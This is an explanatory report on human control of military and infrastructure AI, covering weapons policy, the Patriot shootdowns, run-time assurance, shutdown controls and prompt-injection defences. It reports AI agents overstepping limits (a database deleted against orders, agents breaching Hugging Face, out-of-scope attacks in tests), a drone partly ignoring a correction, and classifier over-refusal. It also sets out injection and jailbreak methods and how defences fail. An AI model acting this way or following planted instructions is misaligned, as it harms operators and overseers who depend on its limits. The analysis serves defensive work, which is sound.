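The main American rules on human control of weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, meaning someone who approves each attack, though people often say it does.

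The directive doesn't define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, pointed out when the 2023 version appeared. CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had not changed from the earlier directive and had long been central to the American position in United Nations talks. One reason to keep the phrase loose is that weapons differ in how much time they allow for judgement. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, while a drone searching for vehicles can wait for an answer, so one fixed amount of judgement wouldn't suit both. But the loose wording also means that a tester can't measure compliance.

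The definitions are more exact. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", meaning their design lets an operator intervene and end an engagement before damage reaches unacceptable levels. A weapon that can do unacceptable damage in 10 seconds doesn't meet that last condition if its operator needs 40 seconds to intervene, even if the off switch works.

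Several other requirements can also be tested:

- Weapons must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intends. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator.
- Trained operators must have clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.
- Testing must cover adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures.
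- Before a newly reviewed autonomous weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Ending the engagement matters most when an enemy has jammed communications. The weapon then can't get further input from its operator, so stopping is the only course still permitted. This stop needs no human action, but it covers only limits that the weapon can check for itself, such as time and position.

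Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. This review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons or, in circumstances the directive lists, to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

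The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so an agent that attacks computer networks is clearly outside it. Systems that are not weapons are excluded too, so the directive may not cover the language model in Maven, which advises on targets but does not fire weapons. This is arguable, because the Department of Defense counts weapons that find or prioritise targets for an operator as semi-autonomous.

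In its *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (Office of the Federal Register, 2026), dated 5 June, the White House ordered an update of the 2023 text within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. At the United Nations, the United States and Russia forced the removal, from a proposed framework on autonomous weapons, of a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

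*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of targeting doctrine that the military approved in April without announcing it. The revision anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That assurance is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons once they pass review.

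In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to support an estimate for the whole Pentagon, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, monitoring is hard to add late because it requires logs, alarms and staff.

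### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The military has already supervised a weapon that works faster than its crew. Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch interceptors automatically. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The first system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the second had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

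The British board of inquiry found that the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. That was longer than the 40 seconds in the account example, but still not enough. The crew sent an identification query to the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, probably because the equipment had failed. They lacked a full link to the wider air defence network, which might have shown them that the aircraft was friendly. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms, and the criteria for classifying something as a missile were too broad. The inquiry concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

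The humans in this case had the authority to hold fire and a working way to do so, but they had no information that would have given them a reason to. Everything on their screens came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in its 2005 report on Patriot. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach was meant for heavy missile attacks, when people can't keep up. In Iraq the enemy fired few missiles. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

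Those proportions make even a good classifier unreliable. Suppose it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile nearly a third of the time, even though the classifier's error rate is only 0.01%.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control. That was sensible for Iraq but not for every situation, because a crew that pauses over every track during a real barrage will let missiles through. It would be better to vary the automation with the threat and give the crew a second source of information, such as flight plans or another radar. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and training, but a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles appears to be exempt from senior review because an operator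 supervises it.

### Agents that went beyond their authority

Patriot crews knew that their system could fire, but users of AI agents have repeatedly found that an agent could do more than they expected. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told the agent to make no changes. The agent reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent exceeded its authority in an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

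In a much larger incident between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out and then moved to contain them. A faster off switch would not have helped much, because for most of that time OpenAI didn't know that its agents needed to be stopped.

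The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured a similar tendency under controlled conditions, The Next Web reported in September 2026. In a full simulation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, completed supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks reach victims through software or services they trust.

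AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These are separate filters that block dangerous cyber activity, so the 29.2% rate measures how the model behaves without one of its main safeguards, not how often the released product would attack anyone. This matters for critical systems because safeguards sometimes fail. The chance of at least one such attack also rises over repeated runs, even at the lower rate. If runs were independent, it would reach about 97% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol after ten runs under the test conditions.

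OpenAI has since held back a model over this kind of behaviour. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Stopping a model before release is far easier than stopping it once a hospital or a headquarters depends on it.

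### Setting limits before the agent starts

After the database deletion, Replit separated its customers' test databases from their live ones. An agent that can reach only a test database can't delete live data, even if it misreads its instructions. Operators can limit most agents in the same way, for example by letting them read files but not change them, or draft messages but not send them. Ordinary software enforces these limits.

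Fixed permissions don't catch damage that builds up from small steps, each of them allowed. For this Sahoo proposes an irreversibility budget. Every tool call gets a score from 0, for an action that is easy to undo, to 1, for one that is permanent. Software adds up the scores:

I = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

Here ι(a₁) is the score of the first action and ι(aₜ) is the score of the latest. When I reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. If the limit is 5 and sending a report to an ally scores 0.5, the agent can send ten reports before it has to pause.

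A limit on the total score is easy to enforce, but the scores are hard to get right. Disconnecting one of two power lines into a city is harmless while the other is working. Disconnecting the second causes a blackout, yet it would naturally get the same score because it is the same type of action. A useful budget would have to score each action according to the circumstances, which for complicated systems may take as much judgement as the agent's own task.

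Sahoo also proposes measuring whether corrections work with a correction impact ratio, which divides the change in behaviour after an order by the change the operator intended. In his worked example, falsified sensor data causes surveillance drones to wrongly identify a valuable target near a river crossing, and the commander tells them to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so its ratio is 0.4.

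That ratio feeds into an overall control score, which equals the lowest of six measures and determines how much freedom the drones keep. Above 0.8 they operate normally. Between 0.4 and 0.6 they may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they go to a predefined safe state. Using the lowest measure is a good choice because in an average, excellent communications could mask a drone's failure to follow orders.

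The thresholds are less convincing. Sahoo divides the ratio of 0.4 by a target of 0.6, giving the disobedient drone a score of 0.67, which triggers only closer monitoring. The group loses its freedom in the example because a different measure, based on the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's, has fallen to 0.58. A drone that ignored more than half of an order for some other reason would have kept its full powers. The scenario is also invented, so it illustrates how the parts are meant to fit together but doesn't test whether they would work. Graduated limits are still a better idea than a single off switch, because they give a supervisor with a 10% suspicion a less disruptive option than stopping everything.

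### Run-time assurance

Engineers have a stronger method for physical systems, called run-time assurance. A complex controller, such as an AI model, operates freely until the system nears a safety limit, and then a simple controller takes over. The method has four parts, which a water tank can illustrate.

The safe set is the collection of conditions that engineers accept. For the tank, it is every water level up to 100%. The monitor is a small program that reads the level and checks how close it is to the edge of the safe set. The verified backup is a controller simple enough for engineers to prove, or test exhaustively, that it does its job, which here is to close the inlet valve. The switching rule determines when the backup takes over:

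switch when current level + (fastest possible rise × time the backup needs) ≥ 100%

If the water can rise by 1% a second and the backup needs 5 seconds to close the valve, the level may rise another 5 points after the backup takes over. The backup must therefore take over at 95% to keep the level from passing 100%.

A real installation needs more margin. If the level can rise by one point between the monitor's once-a-second checks, and the sensor can read one point too low, control has to switch away from the AI at 93%. Engineers also set a lower level, perhaps 80%, at which the AI gets control back. Without it, control could pass back and forth every few seconds.

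The calculation doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the method suits models that nobody can fully explain. Even if the AI is badly trained or under an attacker's control, the worst it can do is fill the tank at 1% a second, which the switching rule already allows for. The US Air Force uses the same idea to protect pilots from their own errors. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on the F-16 since 2014, predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

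The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If heavy rain makes the tank fill at 1.5% a second, a takeover that starts at 95% ends at 102.5%, and the tank overflows. The guarantee also fails if the AI or an attacker can alter the sensor reading or block the valve, so the monitor and the backup need their own sensors, power and computer. An attacker who can't make the tank overflow might still push the level to 95% repeatedly and keep the backup in control all day, in which case the plant would be safe but might not do its job.

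A monitor and backup can't enforce an instruction like "give sound intelligence advice". The monitor can't measure how sound an assessment is, and engineers can't draw a boundary around the safe set because the same sentence can be sound one day and wrong the next. There is also no known maximum rate at which advice goes bad. The backup would have to be a simple, verified program that gives sound intelligence advice, and an agency with such a program wouldn't need the AI.

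Software can check some limits on an intelligence system. It can confirm that every report cited in a summary exists, that the quotations match and that the model opened only files it was cleared to see, but not that the conclusion follows or that the summary includes everything important. Similarly, a monitor can keep a drone inside a map boundary, but no simple program can verify that the people below are combatants.

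The power grid control room described earlier falls somewhere in between. If a model recommends more current than a line can carry, a monitor that reads the line's temperature can block or reverse the change. This would have protected the city from much of what the bribed contractor intended, because his false repair report wouldn't change the temperature reading. But the monitor wouldn't detect a cracked support that no sensor covers.

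### Guidance for industrial control systems

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several allied countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, check whether a particular use justifies those risks, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

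The agencies are more sceptical about language models than about AI in general, and advise that these models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology. They accept AI for tasks such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, with people responsible for the decisions that follow. They also recommend sending data out of the control network for analysis, so that the AI system has no permanent route back in. A faulty or hijacked model could then still give bad advice, but couldn't directly operate equipment such as valves.

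This is close to the run-time assurance approach, and it suits plants whose engineers have time to consider an AI's advice. It is harder to follow where AI is useful because it is fast, as in balancing a grid with thousands of batteries. There the operator needs a fast automatic backup as well as a person. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose their manual skills, which would weaken the fallback that the guidance depends on. The principles bind an operator only where a regulator or a contract adopts them.

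### Who should hold the off switch

The incidents of 2026 have revived the argument over whether developers should have to build shutdown controls. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down every copy under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by whether they were used in high-risk settings.

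The Hugging Face breach supports the case for requiring a tested way to stop hundreds of agents at once. OpenAI could act against the agents once it understood what had happened, because they ran on systems it controlled. Without a tested way to stop them together, a developer in that position would have to find and end them one by one.

However, a developer's switch can't reach a copy running on somebody else's computers, such as those aboard a warship with no communications. Where the switch does work, it becomes a target, because an enemy who seized it could disable every system that depends on the model. A government could also order a company to use it to censor a service that people rely on to write and publish. A sudden shutdown could also cut off hospitals and power companies. California's legislators recognised this danger and told developers to consider the effect on critical infrastructure.

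In its June memorandum, the White House chose the opposite priority for national security systems, telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. This requirement is as much about supplier power as about safety. Under it, agencies must be able to stop a model themselves if it goes wrong, without the developer's help.

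Much of the disagreement comes from treating shutdown as one control with one owner. A grid company could hold the switch that moves its batteries from the AI to a simple program, while the developer keeps a separate switch for stopping its own experiments. Each switch would affect only the systems whose safe state its owner understands. The company would need to rehearse the switchover at full load and record the time from the first alarm to stable operation, because that time determines how fast it can safely let the AI act.

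## Instructions hidden in what a model reads

A rehearsed switchover protects a power grid only if someone notices that its AI system has failed, and an attacker who has taken control of the system will try to go unnoticed. Often the easiest way to take control is prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in an email, a web page or a report that the model will read. The model then follows them as though its operator had given them.

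Older software had a similar weakness, called SQL injection after a common database language. Websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed code instead of a name could get the database to run it. Programmers found a reliable fix, which is to send the database a finished command with a blank in it and send the visitor's text separately. The database treats anything in the blank as a name, even if it looks like code.

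A language model has no such blank. Instructions and documents share its context window, and nothing enforces the markers that separate them. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, attributes the problem to this lack of separation.

### How a planted report turns an agent

Suppose an intelligence analyst has an AI agent that can search stored reports, open files and send messages. She asks it to summarise last week's news about a port. An opponent knows that her agency collects articles from a local news site, so he publishes one there with a paragraph meant for software to read, perhaps in white text on a white background.

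The agent searches for the port, and ordinary software adds ten articles to the context window, including the planted one. The opponent's paragraph now sits a few thousand words after the analyst's request, in the same form as the rest of the text. It presents an extra step, such as opening another file or leaving out a certain ship, as part of preparing the summary. If the model treats this step as part of its task, it requests the step in the usual format, and the software carries it out because the agent has permission. The analyst then receives a fluent summary with no sign of the extra step.

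The opponent didn't need a password, and every access control worked as designed. The damage he can do depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can send messages outside the agency can leak files, and even one that can only write summaries can omit a ship from them.

Attackers can also hide instructions in industrial documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that injections planted in documents for six industrial tasks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. In one of these tasks, predictive maintenance, a model works out when equipment will need repair. Injections meant to falsify its result succeeded 97% of the time. The bribed contractor did something similar with his report on the damaged power line. The paper's figures are averages over several models, so they may overstate the risk for the best one.

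### Jailbreaks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user gets a model to do what its developer forbids, from prompt injections, in which a third party gets it to do something its user doesn't want. An agency can vet its users, log their requests and close their accounts, but it can't vet everyone who might write a web page the model reads.

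Other researchers use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" more loosely. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a user who got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records, and calls this a prompt injection. Under this report's definitions, it was a jailbreak because the attacker was the user.

Jailbreaks threaten critical systems in two ways. An insider can use one to get past limits that the operator relies on, and an outsider can jailbreak a public model to help plan an attack on the system.

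How easily this works depends heavily on the developer. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks from 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. They used 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-chosen ones to request help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

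The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The expert's combinations yielded 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that much better safeguards than Grok's are possible. But all the combinations were fixed in advance, and the researchers left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which they expect to work better against the most robust models.

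For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators from GAO, Congress's audit office, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in the spring. They asked two of the models for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms resisted at some point by refusing, removing material or suspending an account. The investigators persisted, got past these safeguards with common techniques, and obtained a usable plan from each platform in less than 12 hours.

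The evidence has limits. GAO accepted Anthropic's point that GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO also didn't measure whether the models were faster than an ordinary web search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* lists errors in the plans, including inaccurate maps and a date on which no event was scheduled. OpenAI reran the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, but GAO has not verified that result.

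GAO's investigators obtained terror plans from Claude and ChatGPT, although Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for either developer's models. These results are compatible because the investigators needed only one plan from each platform and could reword their requests after every refusal, whereas a universal jailbreak had to work unchanged on most requests. Someone attacking a particular power grid would also need only one plan and could keep rewording the request. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Kevin Walsh of GAO concluded that the companies don't fully control their own products.

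### Why a low success rate is not enough

An attacker usually gets more than one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

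Real attempts are rarely independent. The same text sent to the same model tends to get a similar result each time, so the formula can overstate how much repetition helps. When CAISI tried each of five kinds of attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been practically certain. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model in November 2025, shows the same effect with varied attacks. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after 100, compared with the 99% expected if the attempts were independent. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

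The defender can also learn from failed attempts. Suppose that each failure has a probability d of being noticed, and that the operator then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that he ever succeeds, however long he keeps trying, is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

Suppose an attacker repeatedly hides instructions in documents that a model reads. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected and ending the attack, he has about a 17% chance of succeeding before he is caught. Without detection, he would succeed eventually. An operator who logs and investigates suspicious documents can therefore gain as much as one who waits for a more robust model.

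### What tests of injection have found

CAISI's first tests, published in January 2025, ran an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces with email, banking, travel and chat tools. In each test, the user gives the agent an honest task, and a hostile task is hidden in the material the agent reads. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then designed attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and scoring them on others, and the success rate rose to 81%.

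The new attacks also worked in three workplaces they were not written for. The model is long out of date, but the rise of 70 percentage points came entirely from better attacks. A buyer can therefore learn little from a low score against last year's attacks.

Public competitions pay people to invent new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it triggered a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, text in a fake marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the inbox summary.

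The contestants succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants were not running out of ideas. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attacks were easier in some ways in the contest than in real life, because contestants could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover both. Contestants also had only one turn, so the contest did not measure attacks that build up over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

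Newer models do better, though unevenly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from a tracker Gray Swan launched in late 2026. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. If the attacks were independent, each would succeed about 0.16% of the time against Gemini and 17% against Nemotron, and at least one of 100 attacks on Gemini would succeed 14% of the time.

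Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. Such models appeal to operators who need to run AI on a closed network or a ship, but in the tracker's results they were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed models. Operators who host a model themselves also have to supply any outside filters that a commercial service would have provided.

### Training a model to resist

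Developers can train models on examples of prompt injection so that they learn to keep doing the user's task. OpenAI automated this with GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models and keeps in-house. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red was rewarded for each successful attack, while the defending models were rewarded for resisting and still finishing their work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. It beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

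After training on these attacks, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported no loss of general ability and no more needless refusals. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeeded. The lower rate mainly shows that a model can learn to resist the attacker it trained against.

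Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested whether such resistance survives an attacker who adapts. They designed an attack for each of 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. In the automated versions, software repeatedly generated candidate texts, scored the results and varied the best ones. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

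One of them was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and its failure rate went from 2% to 96%. Two simpler defences rely on wording, one by marking the trusted text with special characters and the other by repeating the user's request after the document. Attackers beat both more than 95% of the time, although older attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. In a competition with more than 500 people, human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

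These attackers had plenty of computing power and, for some defences, could see the defence's own confidence scores. Someone attacking a classified network would not get that feedback, but could practise on similar models, because those on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal are versions of commercial products that the attacker can probably buy too. The attacker wouldn't know the operator's exact safeguards, but that would give the operator only limited protection. An attack on MELON, a defence that depends on a hidden test prompt, succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it.

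Training a model on more attacks may not help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection 47.5% of the time and the other copy 27.5% of the time. The test covered only 40 tasks, all chosen because they were weak spots, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern. The researchers think that much of the larger collection repeated the same few tricks in different words. A buyer should therefore ask how many distinct techniques a supplier has tested, since a large number of attacks may include only a few.

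Training an agent to ignore hidden instructions can also make it less useful, because it may learn to abandon a task whenever the material looks suspicious. Even a well-trained model may ignore a genuine order that a commander forwarded by email, which is a problem in an organisation that runs on written orders.

### Filters and what they block

An input classifier, or filter, is a separate model, usually a small one, that scans material before the main model receives it. Nasr and colleagues attacked four of these filters. They got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The injections that worked often resembled ordinary office policy, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many harmless documents. The researchers still consider filters worth having because they are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks.

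Filtering out suspicious documents can severely limit an agent's ability to do its work. When a filter called PromptGuard flags a document, it discards the whole document, including any facts the agent needed. In one test with a small model under attack, the agent behind PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks, Help Net Security reports. An opponent could exploit this by adding suspicious phrases to a genuine report so that the agency misses it.

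Filters have worked better against jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. An early version needed about 20% more computing power and refused many legitimate requests. In a public test in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels of the system after five days.

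Needless refusals have since become less common. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and says the safeguards are as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. This would affect military cyber teams more than most customers, because their authorised work looks much like an attack.

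### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit the consequences. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich describe CaMeL, a system that splits the work between two models.

Suppose the analyst asks for a summary of reports on the port to be sent to her section head. The first model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds the reports, extracts their main points and sends those points to the section head. The second model reads the reports and fills in values such as "main points", but it can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each action, it checks a rule, for example that a recipient's address must come from the analyst, not from a report.

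The planted paragraph can still contain a request for another file, but the model that reads it can't open one. The software puts the second model's answers in a blank, like the visitor's text in a database command, and doesn't treat them as orders. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the paragraph won't defeat it.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The protection would limit an intelligence agency more than this seven-point drop suggests, because the first model has to plan the work before anyone has read the reports. It therefore can't carry out an open-ended request to follow up on anything that looks odd, which is much of an analyst's work. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the rules send too many decisions to the analyst for approval, she will start approving them without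 thinking.

CaMeL also restricts actions but doesn't check whether what the second model writes is true. That model still reads the planted article and can leave out the ship. In the power grid, the same design would prevent instructions hidden in a maintenance report from triggering commands to equipment. But the model could still record a damaged line as repaired, so the grid would still need its independent monitor.

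### Working across classification levels

Governments control where information goes by labelling each document, for example as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret, and forbidding people to copy its contents into anything with a lower label. Software can apply similar rules to an agent, with a second label for trust. Whatever the agent writes gets the highest secrecy level and the lowest trust level of anything in its context window. The labels have to be based on the whole context window because nobody can tell which passages influenced a given sentence.

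| What the agent has read | Label on everything it writes | What the software blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A public news article | Unclassified, untrusted | Consequential actions without a person's approval |
| A Secret report by the agency's staff | Secret, trusted | Sending anything to an unclassified system |
| Both | Secret, untrusted | Both of the above |

In the last case, the planted article might tell the agent to email the Secret report to an outside address. The software would block the email because of the report's label, even if the model were fooled. If the article led the agent to try to redirect a surveillance satellite, the software would also block that until an officer approved it.

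Under this rule, labels can rise but never fall. If the agent opens one Top Secret file in the morning, everything it writes for the rest of that session is labeled Top Secret, including a message about a meeting room. Colleagues with lower clearance can't read this work even when it contains no secrets. A person can review a text and lower its label, but this takes time, and the reviewer could miss a secret that an injected instruction led the agent to hide in harmless-looking wording.

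An agency can reduce the problem by running a separate agent at each classification level and letting information move only upwards. The Top Secret agent can use the unclassified agent's summaries but can't send anything back. It can't ask the unclassified agent to search the web for a particular ship, because the search would reveal which ship interests the agency. But the planted article can still move upwards, since it is unclassified. Its trust label has to move with it, or the article will look more reliable at each step.

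### When one agent misleads others

That label is easily lost when agents write to one another. Suppose the analyst's agent passes its summary to a planning agent, which passes a plan to a logistics agent. The planning agent receives the summary from within its own organisation, with no sign that one sentence came from a stranger's website. If its training gives colleagues' messages more weight than web pages, it will give that sentence more weight than it would have on the website. The sentence may contain a false claim or a further instruction. It may also contain an instruction for each agent to copy the sentence into everything that agent writes, and Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research on such self-propagating attacks. Operators can make these attacks harder by having agents exchange fixed fields, such as a ship's name and position, instead of free text.

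A natural safeguard is to have several agents do the same job and compare their answers. Computer scientists have studied this since Lamport, Shostak and Pease described the Byzantine generals problem around 1980. A group of generals must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors who may tell different people different things. If there are n members and up to f traitors, and messages carry no unforgeable signature, the loyal members can be sure of agreeing only when

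n ≥ 3f + 1

The reason is easiest to see when messages can also arrive late. In a group of n members with up to f traitors, all the traitors may stay silent, so the group must be able to decide after hearing from n − f members. But the silent members may be loyal and slow, in which case f of the answers received could come from traitors and only n − 2f from loyal members. The loyal answers must outnumber the traitors' answers, so n must be greater than 3f. A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one traitor and seven to tolerate two.

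The formula is useful only if someone can put a limit on f. Engineers can estimate that limit when computers fail independently. But when four copies of the same model read the same planted report, whatever fools one will probably fool them all, so f is 4 and the group needs 13 members. If the operator adds nine more copies to reach 13, f also becomes 13 and the group is again too small.

Using different models gives only limited protection. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. A weak model is therefore a poor check on a strong one. A second model should be at least as robust as the first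 and should work from different sources, because even honest agents can agree on a falsehood if they all read the same false report.

### Whether anyone can eliminate injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely did, because current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. It advises designers to assume that a model can be confused and to use ordinary software to limit the harm. It also suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system where the remaining risk is too high.

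The main developers broadly agree. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to about 1%, but it called this rate a meaningful risk and wrote that no browser agent is immune.

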